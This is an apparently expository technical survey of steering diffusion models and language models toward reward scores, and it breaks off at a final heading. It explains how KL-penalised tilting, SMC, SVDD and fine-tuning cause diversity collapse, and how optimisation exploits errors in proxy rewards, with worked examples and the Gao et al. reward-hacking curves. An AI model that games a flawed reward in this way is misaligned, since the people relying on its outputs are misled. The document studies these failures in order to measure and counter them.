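# Reward over-optimisation and diversity collapse in steered generative models, and what top-quantile evaluation shows

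## Generative models, rewards and the ways to steer

Steering a generative model means pushing its outputs toward a high score on some measure of quality. This can lead to two failures, reward over-optimisation and diversity collapse. In over-optimisation, the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. In diversity collapse, the outputs lose most of their variety. Both can occur in models of images, molecules, DNA and text. Some papers on steering summarise their results with top quantiles of the score. How much readers can learn about either failure from these quantiles depends on what the quantiles measure.

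### Generative models and diffusion

A generative model is usually a neural network that produces new examples resembling its training data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats the training data as samples from an unknown distribution. Training fits a second distribution to these samples, and generating an image or a molecule means drawing a sample from the fitted distribution. The base model is the generative model before any steering, and p_base(x) is the probability it assigns to an output x.

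Steering moves the model away from p_base, and the usual measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence for short. For two distributions p and q it is

KL(p ‖ q) = the average, over outputs x drawn from p, of log p(x) − log q(x).

KL(p ‖ q) is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It generally differs from KL(q ‖ p). If p gives some probability to outputs that q can never produce, KL(p ‖ q) is infinite.

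Much of the work on steering concerns diffusion models, which learn to undo noise. Their forward process takes a training image and ruins it gradually. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, write one step of it as

x_n = √(1 − β_n) · x_(n−1) + √β_n · (random Gaussian noise),

where β_n is a number between 0 and 1. Each step shrinks the image a little and adds a little static, and after enough steps only static remains. During training the network receives an image at some noise level and has to predict the noise in it.

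Sampling reverses this process, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates how much of the current state is noise, and the sampler removes part of that estimated noise and adds a little fresh randomness. The standard version takes about 1,000 steps, according to Lai and colleagues, but faster samplers exist. *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used 50 steps for the image model Stable Diffusion v1.5. The early steps settle the overall layout, and the later ones fill in detail.

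At every step, the network's output also implies an estimate of the finished sample. A perfectly trained network's estimate would be the average of all clean samples that could have produced the current noisy state, so it is blurry at the start and sharpens as the noise is removed. Several steering methods use this estimate.

DNA is a string of letters, so Gaussian noise can't naturally be added to it. Masked diffusion models instead replace the letters with a blank symbol in the forward process and learn to fill in the blanks. Most language models write text one piece at a time, with each piece depending on those before it.

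### Proxy, true and held-out rewards

A reward is a function r(x) that gives each output a number, with higher numbers being better. The true reward is the quality that people actually want. Measuring it is often slow or expensive, so steering generally uses a proxy reward, a substitute that a computer can evaluate thousands of times. A held-out reward is a separate scorer that is not used for steering. Researchers use it in place of the true reward to evaluate the result.

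For images, a common proxy is the LAION Aesthetic Predictor V2, a learned model that rates how attractive a picture is. The true reward would be how much people like the picture. A second scorer can serve as the held-out reward. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), for example, uses PickScore, a model of human preferences between images, to check a proxy other than the aesthetic score. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) checks the aesthetic score in the same way. It trained every method until the score came close to 6.0, then compared the methods on the remaining metrics.

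For molecules, the proxy may be a docking score, a program's estimate of how strongly a small molecule would bind to a target protein. The true reward is the binding strength that a laboratory would measure. Li and colleagues used QuickVina 2 to compute docking scores for four proteins, and flipped the sign so that a higher number meant stronger binding. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AutoDock Vina, which is fast but less accurate, with Glide, which is slower but more accurate. A slower program like Glide could serve as the held-out reward, though two docking programs may well share some mistakes.

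The DNA example concerns enhancers, stretches of DNA that raise the activity of a gene. Li and colleagues used Enformer, a neural network, to score candidate sequences by their predicted enhancer activity in HepG2, a human liver cell line. The true reward is the activity one would measure after putting the sequence into these cells. A second predictor, trained on measurements not used to train the first, would make a reasonable held-out reward.

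A held-out reward is also a proxy for the true reward. Steering can exploit errors in a reward, so a held-out reward helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the reward used for steering.

### What steering aims at

If the only goal were a high proxy reward, any output with a high score would do, including a meaningless one. The usual objective therefore adds a penalty for leaving the base model. It asks for the distribution p that maximises

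(expected reward under p) − α · KL(p ‖ p_base).

Uehara and colleagues call the second term "naturalness": it keeps the outputs looking like things the base model would produce. The temperature α sets the price of moving away. The best p has an exact formula, the tilted distribution:

p(x) = p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/α) / C,

where the constant C makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is a rearrangement. For any p, the objective equals α·log C minus α times the KL divergence from p to the tilted distribution. The first part does not depend on p, and the second is smallest, at zero, when p is the tilted distribution itself.

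The factor p_base(x) gives a low weight to outputs that the base model rarely produces. A high reward can offset this through the factor exp(r(x)/α), which multiplies an output's weight by about 2.7 for each additional α of reward. Suppose a base model can produce only two outputs, A with probability 90% and reward 1, and B with probability 10% and reward 2. The tilted distribution gives B a probability of about 11% at α = 10, 23% at α = 1, 86% at α = 0.25, and more than 99.9% at α = 0.1.

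As α goes to infinity, exp(r(x)/α) approaches 1 for every output, and the tilted distribution approaches the base model. As α goes to 0, all the probability concentrates on the highest-reward output that the base model can produce (tied outputs share it in proportion to their base-model probabilities), so variety shrinks. The restriction to outputs the base model can produce may exclude little, because a neural network often gives some tiny probability to very strange outputs. At a small enough α, a high proxy reward can make one of these the most likely output.

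Published values of α need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues recommend α = 0 for their own method and used it in their experiments. This is in theory the most extreme setting, but their sampler does not reach that extreme because at each step it only picks the best of 20 candidates from the base model for images, and the best of 10 in the other domains. When α is zero, the number of candidates mostly determines how strongly the method steers.

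### Four families of steering

The formula for the tilted distribution does not tell anyone how to draw from it. Computing C would mean summing over every possible output, and the reward applies to finished samples while a diffusion model spends most of its time on unfinished ones. Many methods therefore use a look-ahead value, an estimate of the reward to which a half-denoised state will lead. Its exact form is

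v(x_t) = α · log of the average of exp(r(x_0)/α),

where x_t is the current state and the average runs over all the finished samples x_0 that the base model might still make from it. Uehara and colleagues show that a sampler which reweights every denoising step by exp(v/α) draws exactly from the tilted distribution. Nobody has the exact v. One can train a network to predict the final reward from noisy states, or simply feed the model's current guess at the finished sample into the reward function. The second option costs no training, but early in sampling it scores a blur.

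The simplest way to steer is best-of-N, which draws N finished samples from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It works with any reward we can compute and needs no look-ahead. It is inefficient when good outputs are rare, since finding a one-in-a-million output takes about a million draws.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) runs a batch of samples in parallel and, at certain steps, copies those with a promising look-ahead value and drops others. Step-by-step selection, which Li and colleagues introduced as SVDD, treats each sample separately. For each one, the sampler draws several candidates for the next denoising step and keeps one according to its value. Copies of one strong sample therefore cannot fill the whole batch, as they can in SMC.

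Gradient guidance nudges each denoising step in the direction that increases the estimated reward fastest. The reward, or a network that imitates it, must have a usable gradient, and a docking program has none. The method is also slow because the gradient calculation runs backward through the entire generator at every step (Jeon and Kim, 2026, *RadAG*).

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Reinforcement learning treats the denoising steps as a series of decisions and makes the decisions that led to high rewards more likely. If the reward has a gradient, the trainer can instead backpropagate it through the denoising steps to find how each weight affected the reward. The tuned model then samples without any extra search, but *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training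 takes a lot of compute and usually has to be repeated for a new reward.

The choice between these families depends partly on how far the desired outputs are from what the base model already produces. Wang and colleagues observe that samples in ordinary SMC mostly follow the base model, so the method needs a very large batch when high-reward outputs are rare. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning may do better than their method when the goal is a large change. They also see staying close to the base model as a safeguard, since fine-tuning often drifts into regions where the reward model is unreliable. A KL penalty during fine-tuning restrains that drift, but according to *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), it also slows reward growth by pulling the model back toward the base.

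### What a top quantile is

To compare steering methods, researchers draw many samples with each one, score them all, and boil the scores down to a few numbers. Li and colleagues report what they call the "top 10 and 50 quantiles", each with an interval for its uncertainty. A quantile is a cut-off in a sorted list. Take ten made-up scores:

3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 12

The top-50 quantile is the median, the cut-off that half of the scores reach or exceed. Here it is 5.5, between the fifth and sixth scores. The top-10 quantile, or 90th percentile, is the cut-off that the best 10% reach or exceed. With ten scores, the best 10% is a single score, 12, and any cut-off above 8 and up to 12 separates it from the rest, so the value depends on the rule used. A common rule, which interpolates between neighbouring scores, gives 8.4. With a thousand scores, the gaps are usually so narrow that the rule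 hardly matters.

The top-10 quantile is the cutoff score for the best 10% of samples, so among 1,000 samples it is about the score of the hundredth best. Readers could mistake it for the mean of the best 10%, which in this list is 12, while the quantile is 8.4. They could also mistake it for a result about the ten best samples. If those ten all doubled their scores, the quantile would not change, while the mean of the best 100 would rise by a tenth or more.

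In the comparison by Li and colleagues, half of the images from unsteered Stable Diffusion had an aesthetic score of at least 5.62 (the top-50 quantile), and one in ten scored at least 5.98 (the top-10 quantile). The top-50 quantile describes a typical image, while the top-10 quantile is closer to what a user gets by making several images and keeping the best. With ten independent draws, the chance that at least one reaches the top-10 quantile is about 65%.

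## How selecting for reward narrows the samples

The usual steering objective balances expected reward against a KL penalty for diverging from the base model. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that without the penalty, the optimal distribution puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output.

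### Pure reward maximisation

Expected reward is the average of the outputs' rewards, weighted by their probabilities. It can't exceed the highest reward, and reaches it only when every output with a lower reward has zero probability. Suppose a model produces image A, with reward 8, half the time and image B, with reward 7.9, the other half. Its expected reward is 7.95. Dropping B raises this to 8, even if B looks nothing like A. A text-to-image model has a separate expected reward for each prompt, so the optimum is one picture per prompt.

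If several outputs tie for the highest reward, any distribution over them is optimal, including one that always produces the same output. A pass/fail reward is the extreme case, because all passing outputs tie. Samples can stay varied in these cases, but the objective doesn't favour variety.

The lemma describes the optimum over all possible distributions. A real network may be unable to represent that optimum, and training usually stops before reaching it. So the lemma gives the direction training pushes a model, and experiments are needed to measure how far the model moves.

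Jena and colleagues call this collapse "reward hacking" and argue that it is unavoidable under pure reward maximisation, however good the reward. They disagree with *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023), which treats the same kind of collapse as a sign of deficiencies in existing rewards. The lemma supports Jena and colleagues on diversity. Even a perfect measure of image quality has the single-point optimum if it scores each image separately and has a unique best image. A reward would have to score several images together to favour variety. Errors in the reward do, however, determine whether the surviving image is any good.

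As a remedy, Jena and colleagues propose Annealed Importance Guidance, which follows the base model in the early denoising steps and gradually shifts to the fine-tuned model in the later ones. In their tests on two Stable Diffusion models, it generally kept more diversity at a given reward than a KL penalty did. In a user study, 36 participants preferred its images to the fine-tuned model's for both diversity and quality.

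### How the tilt narrows variety

With the KL penalty restored, the best distribution is the tilted one, and some variety survives. A one-dimensional example shows how much. Let the base model draw a number x from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the reward be r(x) = −(x−2)²/2, which peaks at x = 2. The tilted density is then proportional to

exp(−x²/2) · exp(−(x−2)²/(2α)).

The product of two bell curves is another bell curve. Completing the square gives its mean as 2/(1+α) and its variance as α/(1+α).

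| Setting | Mean | Variance | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 | −2.5 |
| α = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| α = 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| α = 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.01 | −0.005 |
| α → 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the gain in reward comes early as α decreases. Going from the base model to α = 1 raises the average reward by 1.75 points and halves the variance. Going from α = 0.1 to α = 0.01 adds less than 0.06 points and removes about nine tenths of the remaining variance. The average reward alone would show that last step as a small improvement, without showing the loss of variety.

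A linear reward, by contrast, shifts the samples without narrowing them. With r(x) = x and the same base model, the tilted distribution is a Gaussian with mean 1/α and variance 1, the same variance as before steering. At α = 0.1 the samples centre on 10 instead of 0. This is very far from anything the base model normally produces, which is dangerous if the reward is unreliable there.

The two examples differ because collapse depends on the curvature of the reward as well as on α. For a Gaussian base with variance 1 and a quadratic reward, the new variance is 1/(1 + c/α), where c measures how sharply the reward curves downward. The first example has c = 1 and the linear reward has c = 0. A reward that curves upward widens the distribution; for example, r(x) = x²/4 at α = 1 doubles the variance.

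Real rewards often have several separate peaks, such as different compositions that all make an attractive picture. Take two groups of images that the base model produces equally often, one with reward 1.0 and the other with 0.9. At α = 1, the tilted distribution splits them about 52 to 48. At α = 0.1 the split is 73 to 27, and at α = 0.01 the second group has a probability of about 1 in 20,000. A difference of 0.1 may be well within a learned scorer's error, so a small α can remove half the variety because of noise in the scores.

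A pass/fail reward again narrows the samples less. All passing outputs get the same reward, so they keep their original proportions relative to each other even as α goes to 0, and the remaining variety depends on how many different outputs pass.

### How a batch comes to share a few ancestors

The tilt is only the target. A sampler that tries to reach it can lose further variety, and sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) does so through copying. The version that Li and colleagues compared with their own method starts from a batch of N pure-noise samples and then repeats these steps:

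1. The base model performs one denoising step on every sample in the batch.
2. Each sample receives the weight exp((v_new − v_old)/α), where v_old and v_new are its look-ahead values before and after the step.
3. The sampler draws N samples from the batch with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. These replace the old batch, so some samples appear several times and others disappear.

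The weight uses the change in value because earlier rounds of resampling have already accounted for earlier progress. Multiplying the weights over all the steps gives the right total preference for high final rewards.

If the last denoising step improved the look-ahead values in a batch of four samples by 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the selection probabilities at α = 1 are 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%, close to an even draw. At α = 0.1 they are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The most improved sample then fills between two and three of the four places on average, and has a 17% chance of filling all four, which becomes almost certain at α = 0.01.

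Resampling loses variety even when all the weights are equal. In a batch of 60, each sample has a 36% chance of never being picked in the 60 draws, so about 38 survive one round. The next round thins out their descendants in the same way. After 50 rounds with equal weights, the final batch descends from only two or three of the original 60 on average, by a standard approximation from population genetics. Unequal weights speed up this loss. These sizes are realistic, since Li and colleagues used a batch of 60 and 50 denoising steps for images.

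Copies can diverge because the base model adds fresh randomness at every later step. How similar they remain depends on when their paths separated. The early denoising steps settle the layout of an image, so two images with a common ancestor late in the process tend to share a composition and differ in details. Li and colleagues found this kind of similarity in a batch of SMC images for the prompt "cat".

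A common safeguard in SMC is to resample only when the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared selection probabilities, becomes too small. In the batch of four it is 3.95 at α = 1 and 2.1 at α = 0.1. Li and colleagues object that it doesn't measure the variety of the samples. They are right, because resampling makes all the weights equal again, which resets the effective sample size to N even if the batch now consists of N copies of one sample. Resampling less often slows the loss of ancestors, but the effective sample size doesn't measure how many are already gone.

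In theory, a large enough batch fixes the problem, because SMC with exact look-ahead values approaches the tilted distribution as N grows. But large image models leave little memory for large batches, and the loss of ancestors in a small batch narrows the samples beyond any narrowing caused by the tilt itself. Tempered SMC, which introduces the reward gradually, is meant to make the selection less severe.

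### Selection within each sample

Soft value-based decoding (SVDD), a method from Li and colleagues, avoids losing ancestors. At each denoising step, it generates M candidates for each sample's next state and draws one with probability proportional to exp(v/α), or keeps the best one if α = 0. Li and colleagues recommend an M between 5 and 20. Sampling takes roughly M times as long as usual, or uses roughly M times as much memory if the candidates run in parallel.

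Each sample descends from its own starting noise, so a batch of 60 still has 60 ancestors at the end. The result for one sample doesn't depend on the batch size, and the method works even with a batch of one.

All the samples are still steered towards the same reward, and picking the best of M narrows a distribution more than the tilt requires. For example, drawing 20 numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 and keeping the largest gives a mean of about 1.87 and a variance of about 0.28. Tilting the Gaussian with a linear reward to reach the same mean would leave the variance at 1. In SVDD, choosing among M candidates reduces the randomness of each denoising step in a similar way. The variety that comes from the starting noise is reduced less, because SVDD doesn't select between samples with different starts. But if the reward strongly favours one composition, separate samples can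 still end up there independently.

The quality of each choice depends on the look-ahead value v, which Li and colleagues call the soft value function. When α is large, v is close to the average reward of the finished samples that could follow. As α shrinks, v moves toward the highest reward still reachable. Suppose a half-denoised state leads to a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. The average is 5, but the soft value is 6.2 at α = 10 and 9.3 at α = 1. A state that always leads to a reward of 6 has a higher average but a lower soft value at both settings.

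Li and colleagues estimate the soft value in two ways. One, Monte Carlo regression, uses squared error to train a network to predict the final reward from intermediate states saved over many runs of the base model. The network therefore learns the average reward, 5 in the example, instead of the soft value. Training on exp(r/α) would target the soft value, but at a small α those numbers become enormous and hard to fit. Li and colleagues therefore recommend the average, even though their sampler at α = 0 should in theory search for the best reachable outcome.

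The other estimate, the posterior mean approximation, is the reward of the base model's current guess at the finished sample. That guess is an average of the possible finished samples, and its reward can differ greatly from their average reward. For example, if a state leads to x = −1 or x = 1 with equal probability and the reward is x², both finished samples have reward 1, but their average, x = 0, has reward 0. The error shrinks as sampling proceeds and fewer finished samples remain possible, but by then much of the layout is fixed.

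Li and colleagues point out that SMC is more exposed than SVDD to errors in either estimate, because its weight uses the values before and after a step and both may be wrong. SVDD only needs to rank or weight candidates for the same next step.

### Collapse during fine-tuning

SMC and SVDD do not change the base model's weights, so its variety returns when the steering stops. In fine-tuning, each update starts from a model that earlier updates have already narrowed, so small preferences can build up over thousands of steps.

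Clark and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this narrowing in 2023. Their method, Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), backpropagates the gradient of the reward through the denoising steps to update small add-on matrices, known as LoRA weights, while the original network stays frozen. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the LAION aesthetic score on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The images improved at first, but as training continued, the models collapsed to very similar, high-scoring images.

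Clark and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding dropout to the aesthetic scorer, but diversity collapsed even at a dropout rate of 0.95. Dropout switches off a random part of the scorer's network each time it rates an image, so an image that exploits one part would plausibly lose its advantage whenever that part is off.

Jena and colleagues explain why dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the scorer, doesn't preserve diversity. The choice of which parts to switch off doesn't depend on the image, so over many updates the model maximises the average score across all the thinned-out scorers. That average is itself a fixed reward function with its own highest-scoring image, so the single-point lemma still applies. Dropout may change which image scores highest, but it doesn't stop the model from losing the others.

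Diversity can also collapse when the prompt set is much larger than 45 short prompts. Jena and colleagues fine-tuned with DRaFT on 50,000 prompts, using rewards trained on human preferences, and still saw a severe loss of diversity. Their fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model, produced six images of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn without the base model's variation in pose and background. More prompts give a model more subjects to draw, but the objective still favours a single image for each.

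The composition collapses even though Jena and colleagues used a variant of DRaFT that computes the gradient through only the last denoising step, when little more than detail is left to decide. The add-on weights are the same at every step, so a change learned from the last step also alters the early ones. Clark and colleagues tested this by switching on the fine-tuned weights for only part of the 50-step sampling process. They had to use them for at least the last 10 to 20 steps to get substantial changes, and using them early in sampling mattered too.

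In theory, a KL penalty should stop the collapse, since the optimum of the penalised objective is the tilted distribution, but its strength is hard to choose. Jena and colleagues tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 50. Stable Diffusion XL gave good images at a weight of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each weight required a separate training run of four hours on eight H100 graphics processors. In the tilt formula, α has the same meaning for every model, but training only approximates that formula because it replaces the KL divergence with an upper bound summed over the denoising steps, and the gradient covers only the last few steps. The same setting can therefore narrow the samples by very different amounts.

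### PPO and LOOP

Reinforcement learning, unlike DRaFT, does not need a reward with a gradient. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, limits how much each update can gain from changing the probability of a denoising step. The "policy" here is the diffusion model, viewed as a rule for choosing the next denoising state.

*A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) compares PPO with leave-one-out PPO (LOOP), a variant it introduces. For each update, PPO generates one image per prompt and compares its reward with a running average of past rewards for that prompt. LOOP generates K images per prompt from the same version of the model and compares each image's reward with the average of the other K − 1. Both methods fine-tuned all the weights of the denoising network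 in Stable Diffusion 2.0.

On the aesthetic task, PPO reached an average score of 6.68 on validation prompts. LOOP scored 6.73 when trained with two images per prompt (K = 2), 7.12 with three and 7.71 with four. These scores are means over three training runs, evaluated with ten images per prompt, and the standard deviations between runs were about 0.1 or less. LOOP's gain over PPO is large compared with this variation at K = 4, but not at K = 2.

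Gupta and colleagues also measured diversity for four prompts: hippopotamus, octopus, snail and cheetah. They converted the images into vectors with CLIP, a model that places images with similar content close together, and averaged the distance between all pairs of images in a batch. PPO had the lowest diversity for every prompt. LOOP with K = 4 had the highest reward and kept its diversity high.

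So one method can earn more reward than another without producing less varied samples. Neither PPO nor LOOP used a KL penalty here, so the lemma gives the same optimum for both. Both would reach it with unlimited training and a flexible enough model, but they can approach it along different paths. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work that found a KL penalty had no effect on final performance, but that work measured performance by reward, and a penalty could preserve variety without changing the reward.

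The LOOP paper suggests that sampling several images per prompt encourages the model to explore different kinds of image. Another possible explanation is the baseline, the average reward against which each image is judged. Suppose the model can draw two equally good octopuses, and the running average lags behind because the model has recently improved. Whichever octopus it draws then scores above the average, and the update makes that one more likely at the expense of the other. Repeated often enough, this can eliminate one of the two by chance. In LOOP, equal rewards among the images sampled for a prompt cancel exactly, so the update is zero.

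The diversity result covers four animal prompts and one reward. LOOP with K = 4 also generated four times as many images per prompt as PPO, and its training took longer. A comparison with the same total number of images would separate the benefit of the leave-one-out baseline from that of extra sampling.

### Constant entropy and falling diversity

Reinforcement learning researchers often watch for collapse by tracking the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are. In diffusion models this warning can fail completely. Gupta and colleagues use the standard set-up, in which the network predicts the mean of each denoising step and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a preset size. For a state with d dimensions and noise variance σ², the entropy of a step is

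(d/2) · log(2πe·σ²).

This formula doesn't include the predicted mean, which is all that fine-tuning changes, so the entropy of every step stays exactly the same however the images change. The same is true of flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models and turn noise into data along smooth paths, if their sampler adds noise of a preset size during training.

A sampler's outputs can become much less diverse without any change in the entropy of its denoising steps. Consider a sampler with one step, whose starting noise is a number drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1. The base model uses this number as the mean of its output and adds noise with variance 0.01, so its outputs have a variance of 1.01. A collapsed model ignores the starting number, always predicts a mean of 2 and adds the same noise, so its outputs have a variance of 0.01, about 100 times smaller. The entropy of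 the denoising step is identical in the two models because both add the same noise.

Fine-tuning doesn't change the entropy of the whole path from starting noise to output, because this is the entropy of the start plus that of the step, and both stay the same. The total also equals the entropy of the output plus the uncertainty about the start that remains once we know the output. If the outputs become less varied, that uncertainty must therefore rise by the same amount. In the base model, we can almost work out the starting number from the output, but in the collapsed model the output gives no information about it because every start leads to the same place.

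Researchers often add a bonus for high policy entropy to keep a model exploring. When the noise has a preset size, this bonus is constant, so its gradient is zero and it has no effect on training. A useful bonus would have to depend on the variety of the finished images, measured, for instance, by the distances between images generated for the same prompt.

A KL penalty does depend on the predicted means. For two Gaussian steps with the same noise, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², so the collapsed model would be penalised for ignoring its starting noise. But the penalty applies to any movement away from the base model, whether or not it reduces variety. With the linear reward at α = 0.1, the tilted distribution has the same spread as the base model, yet its KL divergence from it is 50. In the quadratic example at the same α, the divergence is only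 about 2.4, although more than 90% of the variance is gone.

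## How steering exploits errors in the reward model

Diversity can collapse even when the reward is perfect, but over-optimisation happens only when the proxy reward has errors. If the proxy is unbiased, so that its errors average to zero over all outputs, its highest scores can still be misleading.

### Why a search finds overestimates

An output can score high because it is good, because the reward model overrates it, or for both reasons. Selecting high scores therefore also selects overestimates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise. If both are Gaussian with mean 0, the outputs with proxy reward s have an average true reward of

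s · V_true / (V_true + V_noise),

where V_true and V_noise are the variances of the true reward and the noise. When these are equal, half of any high score is error. If both are 1, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an average proxy reward of about 3.5 and an average true reward of about 1.8, although the average error over all 100 is zero.

Noise of this kind makes steering less effective but not harmful, because the average true reward still rises with the proxy reward, only half as fast. Steering can do harm when the errors are larger for some outputs than for others, as is normal for a learned reward. A reward model learns from a limited set of rated examples, and its scores are extrapolations in regions where it had few. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that strong optimisation pushes a generative model into these regions.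 There, superficial features that accompanied quality in the training data can dominate the score.

Suppose that 99% of a base model's outputs resemble the reward model's training data, and that the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on these familiar outputs and 3 on the unfamiliar 1%. True rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups. About 86% of the outputs with a proxy reward above 4 then come from the unfamiliar 1%. Among outputs with a proxy reward of exactly 4, the average true reward is 3.2 for familiar outputs but only 0.4 for unfamiliar ones. The reward model's errors on unfamiliar outputs average zero, and it underrates as many as it overrates, but a search for high proxy rewards mostly selects the overrated ones.

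A KL penalty only partly prevents steering from exploiting errors in the reward model. It discourages outputs that are rare under the base model, but the reward model is more likely to be wrong about outputs that are rare in its own training data. These are often the same outputs, but they may differ if the reward model was trained on ratings of images from quite different generators.

### A worked example

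The following invented example has four possible outputs. The proxy reward is correct for A, B and C, and far too high for D.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.19 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.01 | 0 | 5 |

Applying the tilted distribution to these outputs, with the proxy as the reward, gives these results:

| Setting | Probability of D | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Mean true reward of the best 10% by proxy |
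|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1% | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.7 |
| α = 2 | 5% | 2.15 | 1.92 | 1.6 |
| α = 1 | 17% | 2.78 | 1.94 | 0 |
| α = 0.5 | 69% | 4.31 | 0.84 | 0 |

Between no steering and α = 1, the mean true reward rises from 1.67 to 1.94, but the true reward of the 10% of samples that the reward model scores highest falls from 2.7 to 0. Without steering, this top 10% is 90% C and 10% D. At α = 1, D is common enough to fill it entirely, although the reward model still scores more than 80% of all samples correctly. The mean true reward peaks at about 1.98, near α = 1.25, and then falls.

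The top-10 quantile of the proxy reward rises from 3 at α = 2 to 5 at α = 1, but this improvement would look smaller if researchers re-scored the best samples with a held-out reward.

The example is constructed to show this pattern, which depends on the proxy making one large error, on a rare output, and ranking that output above all others. If D's proxy reward were 3 instead of 5, C would stay 19 times as likely as D at every α, and the mean true reward would rise towards 2.85. If the proxy instead gave the common output A a score of 5 and D its correct score of 0, the mean true reward would fall from the start.

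The true reward also depends on the steering method. With best-of-N on the original four outputs, the mean true reward rises to 2.6 at N = 10 and drops to 1.1 at N = 100, when D appears in most batches. The peak is higher than under the tilt because best-of-N uses only the ranking. Best-of-N selects D equally often whether D scores 3.1 or 5, whereas the tilt's factor exp(r/α) grows with the size of the overestimate.

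### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Measuring over-optimisation requires the true reward of many outputs, and human ratings are expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore replaced humans with a large "gold" reward model, whose score they defined as the true reward. This model had 6 billion parameters and was used to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs from a language model. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for validation. They then steered a language model with 1.2 billion parameters towards each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold score.

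They measured the distance from the base model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the base model's average gold score set to zero, the steered model's average followed these curves:

- best-of-N: R = d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficient a determines the early gain, and b determines how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b), and returns to the base model's level at d = a/b. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). This second curve can't be right very close to the base model, where its slope is infinite.

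Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by fitting different candidates to the data, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for them. The best-of-N formula has stronger support because they chose it when they had seen results only up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

For best-of-N, they calculated the KL divergence with a standard formula:

KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

For a given N, best-of-N sampling moves the output distribution equally far from the base model whether the reward is useless or perfect, provided no two outputs tie. Let u be the fraction of the base model's outputs that score below a given output. Best-of-N makes this output N·u^(N−1) times as likely as before, since the other N − 1 draws must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs, which is log N plus N − 1 times the average of log u. That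 average is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which doesn't depend on the reward. It is about 1.4 at N = 10, 3.6 at N = 100 and 5.9 at N = 1,000.

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, one value of *a* fitted every proxy size, and *b* shrank as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance at picking the preferred answer. Four times as much fresh data helped, but making four passes over a small dataset didn't.

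The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from steering because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the base model. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early, and didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

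They attribute b mostly to extrapolation, because steering moves the answers away from the reward model's training data. They interpret the decrease in b with larger proxies as a sign of greater robustness. They link a to ordinary noise, which lowers the gain without reversing it. This reading of the curves is plausible, but the experiments did not separate the two kinds of error.

In one test, a small proxy reward model with 12 million parameters scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 selected "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a sentence about a tornado whose winds are full of debris, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. At N = 30,000, the selected answer was a pothole, and the gold score rose again to 0.55. The smooth decline in gold score appears only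 in averages over many prompts.

These measurements depend on the gold model, which is a learned reward model from the same family as the proxies and may share some of their errors. If it does, the curves understate over-optimisation. The curves also don't measure any gap between the gold model and what people want.

### What later work confirmed and revised

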